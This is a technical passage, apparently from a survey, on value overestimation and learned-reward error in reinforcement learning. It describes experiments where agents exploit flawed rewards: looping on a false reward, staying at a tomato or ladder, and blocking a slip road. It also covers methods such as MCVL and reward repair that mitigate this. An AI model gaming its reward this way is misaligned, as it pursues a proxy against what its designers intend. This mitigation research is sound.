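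A single overestimate can also cause failure on a long path, because discounting leaves only small differences between neighbouring values. Thrun and Schwartz calculate that with 10 actions and a path of 60 steps, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.0077 to avoid this, whatever the discount factor, even if all the later values are correct.

They tested the prediction on a simulated robot that received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a collision. Their most successful learning method failed completely at $\gamma = 0.98$, the highest discount factor they tried. With one type of neural network, the learned values often exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

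The formula assumes independent errors, which a neural network's errors rarely are. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove a lower bound that does without this assumption. It requires that all $m \ge 2$ actions have the same true optimal value $V^*(s)$, that the errors sum to zero across the actions, and that their mean square is some $C > 0$. Then

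$$\max_a Q(s,a) \;\ge\; V^*(s) + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

If the errors sum to zero and are not all zero, at least one must be positive, and the theorem gives a lower bound on the largest. For 10 actions with a root-mean-square error of 0.3, the maximum is at least 0.1 too high. It is exactly 0.1 too high when nine actions are overestimated by 0.1 and the tenth is underestimated by 0.9. Typical overestimation rises with the number of actions, and the bound falls only because it describes lopsided cases like this one.

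### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the next action and to value it, so an error that causes an action to be chosen also enters the target. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in *Double Q-learning*, keeps two sets of estimates, trained on separate experiences. One set chooses the action and the other supplies its value. Because the second set's errors did not affect the choice, they are as likely to be negative as positive. The method can instead underestimate the value of the best action, since it may choose a different one.

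Van Hasselt's roulette experiment shows how large the overestimates can be. The player can choose from 170 bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents per dollar on average, or leave the table for a payoff of \$0. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning with a standard learning rate valued every bet between \$22.63 and \$22.67. Double Q-learning came close to the correct values much sooner.

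The deep Q-network (DQN) applies Q-learning with a neural network. It computes its targets from an older copy of the network, called the target network, which stays fixed between periodic updates. Double DQN chooses the next action with the current network and evaluates it with the target network. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared the two algorithms on 49 Atari games, using the same network and settings for both. They checked the predicted values against the discounted return that the best learned policy collected.

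DQN overestimated in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its predicted values rose so far that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and its scores fell as the overestimation began. Double DQN learned much more stably in both games. Its median score over all games was 114.7 per cent, compared with 93.5 per cent for DQN, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100 per cent. When play began from positions taken from human games, the medians were 88.4 per cent for Double DQN and 47.5 per cent for DQN.

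The algorithms differed only in their target formula, so this is good evidence that selection caused much of the damage. But the effect varied by game. DQN played Pong almost perfectly despite slightly overestimating its values, and Double DQN scored only half as much as DQN in Centipede.

*Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) uses a small environment to show why overestimation sometimes helps. One move ends the episode with a reward of 0, and the other leads to eight actions with very noisy rewards. When the noisy rewards averaged 0.1, Q-learning found the best policy fastest because overestimation drew it towards the uncertain region. Double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. When the noisy rewards averaged −0.1, Double Q-learning was fastest.

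Double DQN's current and target networks are also too similar to be independent. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, trained two value functions that each supplied the other's targets. This reduced overestimation more than Double DQN did and gave better overall results across 57 Atari games.

### Bootstrapping from unfamiliar actions

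A system that acts on an overestimate usually corrects it, because the reward it collects is lower than predicted. Learning from a fixed dataset removes this correction. If the dataset contains no example of an action, the critic's value for that action is a guess that no later experience can correct, but the maximum still includes it.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe how such errors accumulate. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the size of the total error in the values after $k$ rounds of backups, and let $\delta_k(s,a)$ be the error newly made in round $k$, when the network fails to match its target exactly. Then

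$$\zeta_k(s,a) \;\le\; \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\,\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')$$

Each round discounts the largest error at the next state and adds a new error, $\delta_k$. If $\delta_k$ never exceeded some number $d$ for any action, the total error would settle at no more than $d/(1-\gamma)$. But training reduces $\delta_k$ only for actions in the data, while the backup takes the maximum over all actions.

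Suppose the data for a state contains only an action worth 1, and the network estimates that an untried action is worth 5. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and with no immediate reward, the backup assigns 4.95 to the action that leads to this state. A neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so learning this higher value may also raise its estimate for the untried action, in which case the next backup starts from a higher number.

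Kumar and colleagues demonstrated the failure on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC) on a fixed dataset collected by an expert policy. When there are too many actions to list, an actor-critic method replaces the explicit maximum with a policy network, called the actor, that learns to choose actions the critic values highly. The predicted values became enormous, while the policy's actual returns were negative. A larger dataset would have helped with ordinary overfitting, but it did not fix this problem because more expert data still contains few examples of what non-expert actions lead to.

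Ordinary actor-critic training often did well on data from a random policy, even though the behaviour in that data was much worse. A random policy tries every action, so this result supports the explanation that unfamiliar actions caused the failure.

The remedy that Kumar and colleagues propose is to restrict the maximum to a set $\Pi$ of policies that stay close to the data. They bound the expected gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible value, after many rounds, by

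$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\,C(\Pi)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_\pi\,\delta(s,a)\Big] + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\right]$$

$\mu$ is the distribution of the data, and $\delta$ is an upper limit on the new error in any round. The proof in the appendix has an extra factor of 2 on the first term. $C(\Pi)$ measures how far policies in $\Pi$ can stray from the states in the data. It equals 1 if $\Pi$ contains only the policy that collected the data, and can be infinite if some policies reach states that are not in the data. $\alpha(\Pi)$ measures how much value one backup loses because the best policy may lie outside $\Pi$.

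The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 90 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 9,900 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The effect of errors in fitting the critic can therefore grow with the square of the horizon, whereas the bound for a reward error under exact backups grows linearly. The second term simplifies to $\alpha(\Pi)/(1-\gamma)$, so the loss from restricting the policy grows more slowly than the possible loss from critic errors.

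A larger $\Pi$ raises $C(\Pi)$ and lowers $\alpha(\Pi)$. Kumar and colleagues restrict $\Pi$ to policies that use only actions the data-collecting policy takes with at least some minimum probability. This constrains a policy's *support*, the set of actions it may take, but not how often it takes each one. If the data came from random behaviour, a policy that had to match its proportions would also act at random, but one that only had to stay within its support could always take the best action. Raising the minimum probability excludes more actions with unreliable values, but also more good actions.

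A gridworld in the paper shows the trade-off. The goal is in the bottom-left corner, but the data comes from a policy that mostly heads for the bottom-right. Unrestricted backups spread large errors from rarely visited regions into well-covered ones. Evaluating only the data-collecting policy avoids most of this spread but gives the values of the wrong route. The support constraint confines most of the error to the rarely visited regions and still allows a good route.

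The practical algorithm, BEAR, enforces the constraint approximately by comparing samples of the actor's actions with samples from a model of the data. When trained on a million steps collected by a partly trained policy, it clearly outperformed both ordinary actor-critic training and an earlier method that kept the policy closer to the data. Its performance still sometimes declined in long training runs.

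### When the reward is wrong as well

None of these experiments used a learned reward model. The rewards were roulette payouts, Atari scores (clipped to between −1 and 1 during training) and the simulator's own reward for HalfCheetah. The inflated values therefore came from errors in the value estimates and from choosing the highest estimate, and are not evidence about reward-model error.

But selection does act on reward errors in the same way. Suppose a system passes through a long series of states, each with 10 equally good actions that all lead to the same next state. The reward model's errors are independent and uniformly distributed between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Under a fixed policy at $\gamma = 0.99$, the errors largely cancel, and their discounted total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about $4\varepsilon$. A backup that takes the maximum picks the most overrated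 action at every step, which adds $0.82\varepsilon$ per step on average and about $82\varepsilon$ in total. This is close to the worst-case limit of $100\varepsilon$, even though the reward model has no overall bias and the backup is computed correctly. The system loses nothing within the series, because the actions are equally good, but the inflated value may lead it to enter the series when a better option is available elsewhere.

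With a learned critic, both kinds of error are present in every value. Let $Q$ be the value under the true reward and $\Delta$ the expected discounted sum of reward errors from the previous section. Critic number $i$ then estimates

$$\hat Q_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \Delta(s,a) + n_i(s,a)$$

where $n_i$ is its own estimation error. The maximum depends only on this sum, so an action can win because of a high $\Delta$ or a high $n_i$. The difference appears when the system tries the action. If $n_i$ was too high, the rewards that arrive are lower than predicted, and training can correct the estimate. If $\Delta$ was too high, the reward model supplies the inflated reward again and confirms the estimate.

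A widely used defence against overestimation trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. It comes from TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) introduced in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. Both critics learn from the same target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(\hat Q_1(s',a'),\, \hat Q_2(s',a')\big)$$

Taking the minimum of two value estimates can produce underestimates, but these usually do less harm than overestimates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that underestimation may slow learning, while overestimation steers the actor towards actions that only seem valuable. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed the minimum from TD3, the average return on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, fell from 4,185 to 850. Removing it made little difference on HalfCheetah.

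To see what twin critics do about a wrong reward, replace $r$ in the target with the proxy reward $r + e$. For a fixed policy, $Q$ and $\Delta$ are the same in both critics, so they come out of the minimum:

$$\min(\hat Q_1, \hat Q_2) = Q + \Delta + \min(n_1, n_2)$$

Substituting this into the target and averaging over next states and actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,y = \underbrace{r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,Q(s',a')}_{Q(s,a)} + \underbrace{e + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\Delta(s',a')}_{\Delta(s,a)} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\min(n_1,n_2)$$

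Taking the minimum of the two critics changes only the last term. The full reward error still enters through the immediate reward and the next state's value. If both critics fit the proxy's values perfectly, they agree and the minimum has no effect.

The table gives an example with three actions. The reward model overrates action B, and the first critic overrates action C.

| Action | True value | Value under the proxy | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Minimum |
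|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Using critic 1 alone would lead to choosing C. Using the minimum of the critics' estimates rules out C, because their estimates for it differ, but leads to choosing B instead. B and C both have a true value of 0.8, while A has a true value of 1.

Noise in the critics makes the minimum lower on average, which may happen to offset some of the proxy's bias. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3, taking the minimum lowers the estimate for a given action by 0.1 on average. But this reduction depends on how much the critics disagree, and they may not disagree most where the reward model is wrong. An ensemble of reward models could lower $\Delta$ itself, provided its members make different errors.

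Other remedies for overestimation don't correct errors in the proxy reward either. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) tested 64 agent designs on 14 control tasks. Layer normalisation, a general technique that rescales a network's internal signals, reduced overestimation more than methods designed for that purpose, including twin critics. It helps the critic fit its targets, but those targets still contain the proxy reward. A support constraint like BEAR's excludes an overrated action only if it is rare in the data.

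Averaging the reward also reduces only random errors. A fixed reward model repeats its errors, so they remain after averaging. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, tested averaging against random noise on a small grid where each step before the goal gives either −12 or +10 at random. Ordinary Q-learning overestimated the starting state's value by 14.43. When they replaced each reward with a moving average of past rewards, it underestimated the value by only 1.42.

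### A small Bellman error does not imply accurate values

People who train these systems can watch the critic's loss, which measures how closely its values match their own targets. The underlying quantity is the Bellman error, the difference between $\hat Q(s,a)$ and the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. What matters for decisions is the value-estimation error, or value error for short. Writing $b$ for the Bellman error and $u$ for the value error,

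$$b(s,a) = u(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,u(s',a')$$

Value errors of the same sign in successive states therefore largely cancel in the Bellman error. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$. If every value is 100 too high, the Bellman error is only $100 - 99 = 1$. If each value is instead too high or too low by 1 at random, the Bellman error also averages 1 in size, although the value errors are 100 times smaller. With this $\gamma$, an average Bellman error of 1 can accompany an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

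This holds even when the data covers every state and action. When transitions are missing, the Bellman error on the data can be zero even though the values are arbitrarily wrong. Suppose the data contains a single step from one state to another, and all rewards are zero. A critic that assigns 99 to the first state and 100 to the second fits this step perfectly at $\gamma = 0.99$, but the correct value of both states is 0.

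Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues confirmed in simulated robotics that a critic with a lower Bellman error can have a larger value error. They compared two ways of estimating the value of a fixed policy. One minimised the Bellman error directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly trained the critic towards targets from a fixed earlier copy. On Humanoid, with the noisiest data, direct minimisation reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, against 484 for fitted Q-evaluation, but its value error was 63 per cent of the average true value, against 10 per cent. Bellman error correlated strongly with value error when the data came from the policy under evaluation and the critics being compared were trained by the same algorithm.

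A low critic loss is even less informative about reward error. A critic that has learned the proxy's values exactly has zero Bellman error, because its values and targets contain the same wrong reward. Its Bellman error under the true reward would be exactly $e(s,a)$, but computing that requires knowing the true reward.

Comparing the critic's prediction with the proxy return the policy collects can expose value-estimation error, as it did in the Atari experiments. Detecting reward error requires comparing the proxy return with the true return. In the corridor with the false reward at the top exit, an exact critic predicts the proxy return correctly and has zero loss, even though the policy's true return is zero.

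## Experiments in small environments where the true reward is known

Researchers need to know the true reward to separate reward error from value-estimation error. In a gridworld, they define it themselves. Gridworlds are also small enough for a computer to find the best policy for any reward almost exactly, so researchers can avoid errors from a learned critic. They can change only the reward function, or only the use of the backup, and measure the effect on the true return.

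### Judging decisions instead of rewards

In control tasks, people usually compare short segments of behaviour. The standard method assumes that they prefer the segment with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, give a case where this seems wrong. Each step has a reward of −1. One segment moves two steps towards a goal, and the other two steps away from it. Both total −2, so the standard assumption predicts no preference, but most people would surely choose the first.

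Knox and colleagues suppose that people instead judge how far each decision falls short of the best one available. This is the optimal advantage,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

which is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. In the example, each step away from the goal has an advantage of −2, because the agent pays for the step and again for undoing it. The two segments therefore total 0 and −4. A segment's regret is this total with the sign reversed.

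There is some evidence that people do this. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), regret described people's choices better than summed reward did. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which people trained a virtual animal. A model of feedback as comments on individual actions fitted the data better than a model of feedback as reward for the learner to maximise.

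*SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model requires people to understand how the whole environment responds to actions. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that regret should depend on the policy that produced the behaviour, and so replaces $Q^*$ with $Q^\pi$ in the formula. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to text.

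If people judge by optimal advantage, a network trained under the standard assumption learns to approximate that advantage. The learner then adds up these estimates as if they were rewards.

### Why exact advantages are harmless and small errors are not

Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. The highest reward in every state is 0, so the best possible return from every state is also 0. The backup therefore adds 0 to each action's immediate reward, and the action's value equals that reward at any discount factor.

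The corridor from the earlier sections shows this. Suppose there is no discounting and every move costs 0.01, including the move through an exit.

| State | True value | Advantage of moving up | Advantage of moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | −0.98 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.99 | −0.02 | 0 |

Now suppose the learned function scores moving down from state 2 at 0.03 instead of 0. An agent that acts greedily, taking the action with the highest score in each state, still moves down everywhere and leaves by the rewarded exit. But if the agent treats the scores as rewards, it gains $-0.02 + 0.03 = 0.01$ each time it moves up from state 3 and back down, and it can repeat this loop forever. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the loop is worth about 5 and leaving is worth 0, so the agent never leaves.

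An error of the same size in the other direction has the opposite effect. If the learned score is −0.03, the greedy agent moves up from state 2, comes back down from state 1, and repeats this forever. Every loop now has a negative total, so an agent that runs the backup leaves by the correct exit.

When transitions are deterministic and rewards are not discounted, the true advantages around a loop sum to the loop's true reward, because the state values cancel. If the penalty for moving is small, this total is close to zero, and a small error can change its sign.

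### The sign of the best loop

Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 gridworlds of 3 to 10 cells. The best policy ends the episode in 60 of them and continues forever in the other 30. They simulated preferences that followed the regret model and fitted a function to them under every combination of three dataset sizes (10, 100 and 1,000 preferences), two segment lengths, and labels with and without noise, for a total of 1,080 runs. In each run they compared acting greedily on the learned function with treating it as a reward and running value iteration, which repeats the Bellman backup until the values settle.

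They hypothesised that value iteration would produce a policy that never ends the episode if the loop with the highest total learned reward has a positive total, and a policy that always ends it if that total is negative. Never ending the episode helps where continuing is best and hurts where ending is best, and the reverse is true of always ending it.

The two methods performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In the 75 runs where they differed, the sign of the best loop predicted the better method 73 times. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal. Knox and colleagues formed the hypothesis while analysing small gridworlds of this kind, so this result is weaker evidence than a successful test in new environments would be.

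Knox and colleagues found stronger evidence of cause and effect by subtracting the highest learned score in each state from all the scores in that state. This keeps the ranking of actions within each state, and therefore the greedy choice, but sets every state's maximum to 0. The difference between the two methods then disappeared in all 90 gridworlds, so the harm came from adding up nonzero maxima over time.

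They do not recommend this adjustment in practice. If people's preferences did reflect summed reward, the adjustment would remove real differences between states and could change the best policy.

The experiment shows that the Bellman backup can turn a small reward error into a wrong choice, but can also prevent a wrong choice. It does not measure how often either happens in larger systems. The preferences were simulated, and the experiment used value iteration, which avoids the estimation errors that a neural critic would add.

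### Anchoring the reward after the episode ends

Nonzero maxima can come from a constant offset in the learned reward, which comparisons between segments of equal length cannot reveal. Knox and colleagues partly remedy this by treating the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which leads only to itself with a reward of 0. Some training segments then run past the end of the episode and include these zero-reward steps. Comparing them with ordinary steps lets the reward model learn where zero lies.

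In 30 larger gridworlds, adding such segments moved the learned maxima closer to 0, especially with more data. Value iteration on the learned function had performed poorly without these segments, and adding them improved it greatly. But the maxima did not reach exactly 0, and Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias towards ending or prolonging episodes often remains.

Treating advantage as reward can also speed up learning. In 100 gridworlds, Q-learning needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true reward, because the best action in each state already had the highest immediate reward. An agent that simply picks the action with the highest learned advantage needs no further learning.

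Knox and colleagues think this may explain why language-model training works well despite a doubtful assumption about preferences. When developers treat a whole response as a single action, as in the contextual bandit described earlier, no value passes from one turn of a conversation to the next, so choosing the highest-scoring response is correct whether the score represents reward or advantage. The difference would matter if developers added up scores across turns.

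### Mistaking value for reward

The result for exact advantages does not extend to state values. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses a world with three states. Each attempt to move from the first state to the second succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. In the second state, the agent receives a reward of $-1$ per step and can either stay indefinitely or move to the third. The third state gives a large reward $M$ and returns the agent to the first.

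With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, going round the full cycle earns an average of 0.97 per step. Suppose a reward model scores the second state at 5 instead of −1 because people see that it leads somewhere good. Under this proxy, staying there earns 5 per step, while the full cycle earns an average of 1.03. An agent that maximises the proxy stays and receives a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible result. Any score above about 0.99 for the second state would have the same effect.

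An advantage function would not reward the agent for staying, because it compares each action with the best one available from the same state. A value function rewards the agent for being in a promising state, so the agent can collect that reward repeatedly by staying there. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward causes this failure when $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. They connect the failure to an agent that was trained on a learned reward in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and stayed at the top of a ladder it had to cross to reach a key.

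### Deciding whether to learn from a new experience

The experiments so far fix the reward function and compare ways of using it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, instead try to keep false rewards out of the training data. Their method, MCVL, first trains a reward model and a critic on data that contains no exploitable errors. When the agent later receives a reward that differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, MCVL carries out these steps:

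1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, but only one of them on the new experience.
2. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states for $n$ steps.
3. It scores each policy by adding up the predicted rewards and the critic's discounted value for the final state and action. The reward model and critic stay fixed during this comparison.
4. It keeps the new experience if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

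The agent thus uses its current values to judge the policy it would have after learning from the experience. If each score is within $\varepsilon$ of the policy's true return, MCVL rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$ and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$. The factor of 2 arises as in the earlier bound on lost return.

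Opryshko and colleagues divide $\varepsilon$ into the largest error in the reward model, $\varepsilon_R$, and the largest error in the critic, $\varepsilon_Q$, both measured against the true reward:

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n\varepsilon_Q$$

This formula assumes that the test runs use the environment's true dynamics and that there are enough of them to average out chance. With the usual gridworld settings of $\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 30$, the multipliers are about 15.7 for the reward model and 0.21 for the critic. Longer test runs reduce reliance on the critic but accumulate more of the reward model's error. Even with a perfect critic, a reward model that is wrong by up to 0.05 could allow a loss of about 1.6, with each reward between −1 and 1. The actual loss may be smaller because the same errors affect both policies and partly cancel.

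Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, each with a deliberate flaw in the reward. In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a false reward of 5. In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for rocks from −1 to 10. In one robot task, an arm receives a bonus of 50 for holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps.

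Agents trained the ordinary way exploited these flaws. In all seven tasks, the true performance of MCVL agents, averaged over 10 runs, was comparable to that of agents trained on the true reward. In Box Moving, 300 steps of initial training in a version without the false reward were enough for every MCVL run to succeed. Without this initial training, MCVL did no better than ordinary training.

A simpler method explains part of this success. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the initial training and used its predictions in place of the observed rewards, without checking new experiences. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed in Absent Supervisor, where the agent should avoid a punishment cell whether or not a supervisor is present, and nine of the ten runs performed worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. In one run of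 a four-legged robot task, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, and the policy's predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed.

A version of the check that compared the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent exploitation. A policy changes only once the critic assigns a higher value to the new behaviour, and by then both the critic and the reward model score it above the old behaviour. Training the copies for many updates while holding the scoring networks fixed reveals the change before the false reward has altered the values used to judge it.

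MCVL needs clean initial data, and it cannot reject a false reward that its reward model has already learned to predict. Its detection became less reliable when Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors from 1 to 10, although this changed only the agent's observations. Very short test runs also caused errors, because a good policy sometimes had to cross low-reward states to reach a better region, while an exploiting policy could stay where it was. In another gridworld, a bucket made every tomato look watered, and MCVL worked only when the test runs used a model that tracked the tomatoes' real condition. In the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

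### Repairing a faulty reward with comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a reward function that a person has written and learns a correction for each transition:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. It then refits $g$ to all the comparisons so far. The training objective adds two penalties to the usual preference loss. The first discourages any correction to pairs that the original reward ranked correctly. The second discourages changes to the better trajectory's reward in pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly, so the easiest way to fix a wrong ranking is to lower the reward for the worse trajectory.

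The experiments cover a small gridworld and three larger simulators. The method collects $k$ trajectories from each of the two policies and compares each trajectory from one policy with each from the other, so each round needs $k^2$ preferences.

| Environment | Flaw in the original reward | Steps per episode | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato gridworld | Pays for visiting a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered | 100 | 361 |
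| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed, so the controlled cars block a slip road | 300 | 361 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health | 5,760 | 1,521 |
| Pandemic policy | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | 192 | 6,241 |

A computer labelled the pairs using the true reward. It compared whole trajectories in every task except the insulin one, where each episode was cut into thirds. Whole trajectories were used partly to avoid the confusion between reward and advantage that Knox and colleagues describe. After two rounds, the repaired reward produced much better policies than any competing method in every environment except traffic, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. In each of the other three environments, the advantage over every competitor was statistically significant in at least one round, with nine runs per method.

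The gridworld shows how learning from scratch can fail. After 1,800 preferences, the data contained many pairs in which the better trajectory visited more tomatoes. The reward model learned to reward every step into a tomato's cell, although the true reward counts only the first visit. The resulting policy stayed at one tomato and collected the false reward repeatedly. This is another reward loop, and it arose from ordinary preference training without a planted flaw. The experiment trained the policy with PPO, so it does not separate the effect of the backup from that of the learned reward.

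The repair depends on the original reward containing some useful information. When the researchers replaced it with a randomly initialised network, the method did not reach near-optimal performance in the gridworld. Repair can also stop too early. If the original reward undervalues the best option, the current policy may beat the reference policy without trying that option, and further comparisons then give no reason to change the reward.

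The researchers also trained new policies on the finished rewards for longer than during the repair. True performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulators, but eventually declined in the insulin simulator.

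## Experiments in simulated control and robotics

In continuous control, a simulated robot adjusts the forces at its joints many times a second. Episodes can last 1,000 steps, and a learned critic estimates the values. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the earlier bound allows a reward error of $\varepsilon$ per step to reduce the true return by up to $200\varepsilon$. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found that a badly wrong reward often doesn't ruin a policy learned offline, from a fixed dataset, even though the bound suggests it should.

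### Training on zero, random and negated rewards

Li and colleagues replaced the rewards in each dataset with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. They then trained policies with five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, which means they score unfamiliar options below their estimated worth. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning (IQL) are popular in practice. The fifth, the decision transformer, predicts actions from past behaviour and a desired return, without a Bellman backup.

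The study covered 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning. The D4RL datasets record three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Hopper's true reward is a bonus for staying upright plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The negated reward therefore penalises staying upright and moving forward.

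The table shows average scores over 10 runs, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. "Medium" data comes from a partly trained policy, "replay" data from many stages of training, and "medium-expert" data from a mix of partly trained and expert behaviour. The imitation column shows scores for a policy trained only to copy the data.

| Dataset and algorithm | Data | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
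|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium, ATAC | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d medium, ATAC | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah expert, ATAC | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Hopper medium-replay, ATAC | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, ATAC | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 62.0 | 68.1 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |

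On the Hopper medium data, ATAC did better with each wrong reward than with the true one. Policies trained with the wrong rewards stayed upright for almost all of the 1,000 steps, compared with 808 steps under the true reward and 457 in the data. The decision transformer scored between 62 and 64 with every reward, so it was equally insensitive to the reward but improved much less on imitation.

Two choices in the experiment favoured the wrong rewards. Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, and kept the setting whose policies scored best under the *true* reward. A developer with only a wrong reward cannot do this. Before training on wrong rewards, the researchers also deleted the transitions in which Hopper or Walker2d falls over.

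The deletions do not explain ATAC's result on Hopper, because ATAC scored only 88.1 with the true reward and the same deletions. CQL's collapse on Walker2d, however, did not require wrong rewards, since CQL scored 2.1 with the true reward and the falls deleted. Li and colleagues suggest that CQL's training targets became less stable without any end-of-episode signals.

### How the backup spreads pessimism

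A pessimistic critic assigns very low values to actions missing from the data. In Li and colleagues' settings for ATAC, the lowest possible target value is −200 at $\gamma = 0.99$, provided that no reward is below −1. Suppose every reward in the data is zero, and an action in the data leads to a state where every available action is missing from the data and valued at −200. The backup assigns $0.99 \times (-200) = -198$ to the action that leads there. If the action before it leads unavoidably to the same state, its value is about −196. The value is still about −73 for an action 100 steps before the missing ones.

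A path that can stay within the data forever has a value of 0. A policy that maximises these values therefore turns away from the edge of the data long before reaching it, although the reward does not favour doing so. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct.

The same arithmetic explains the results with negated rewards. If every familiar step has a reward of −1, an ordinary learner tries to end the episode as soon as possible. For the pessimistic learner, staying in the data forever has a value of −100, while leaving after $k$ steps has a value of $-100 - 100 \times 0.99^k$, which is lower for every $k$.

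This protection depends on how large the penalty is compared with the rewards. Suppose one path has a reward of +1 per step and leaves the data after $k$ steps, while another has a reward of −1 per step and never leaves. The first is worth $100 - 300 \times 0.99^k$, so it has the higher value once $k$ reaches 41. Li and colleagues' guarantee accordingly applies only to algorithms that are pessimistic enough. They prove that such algorithms, given enough data, approximately solve

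$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\hat r}(s_0) \quad\text{subject to } \pi \text{ never leaving the data},$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward in the dataset, right or wrong, and $s_0$ is the starting state.

Imitation has no such long-term constraint, so it may copy an action that is common in the data but leads to a state where the recording stopped. In a gridworld with a key to reach and lava to avoid, Li and colleagues stopped recording whenever the agent touched the lava, but let it remain at the key indefinitely. Pessimistic value iteration reached the key with all three wrong rewards, while imitation failed.

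### Which datasets make a wrong reward harmless

Staying in familiar states produces good behaviour only if the behaviour that can be sustained without leaving the data is good. Li and colleagues call a dataset *positively biased* if every policy that stays within the data and does nearly as well as possible under the wrong reward is also close to optimal under the true reward.

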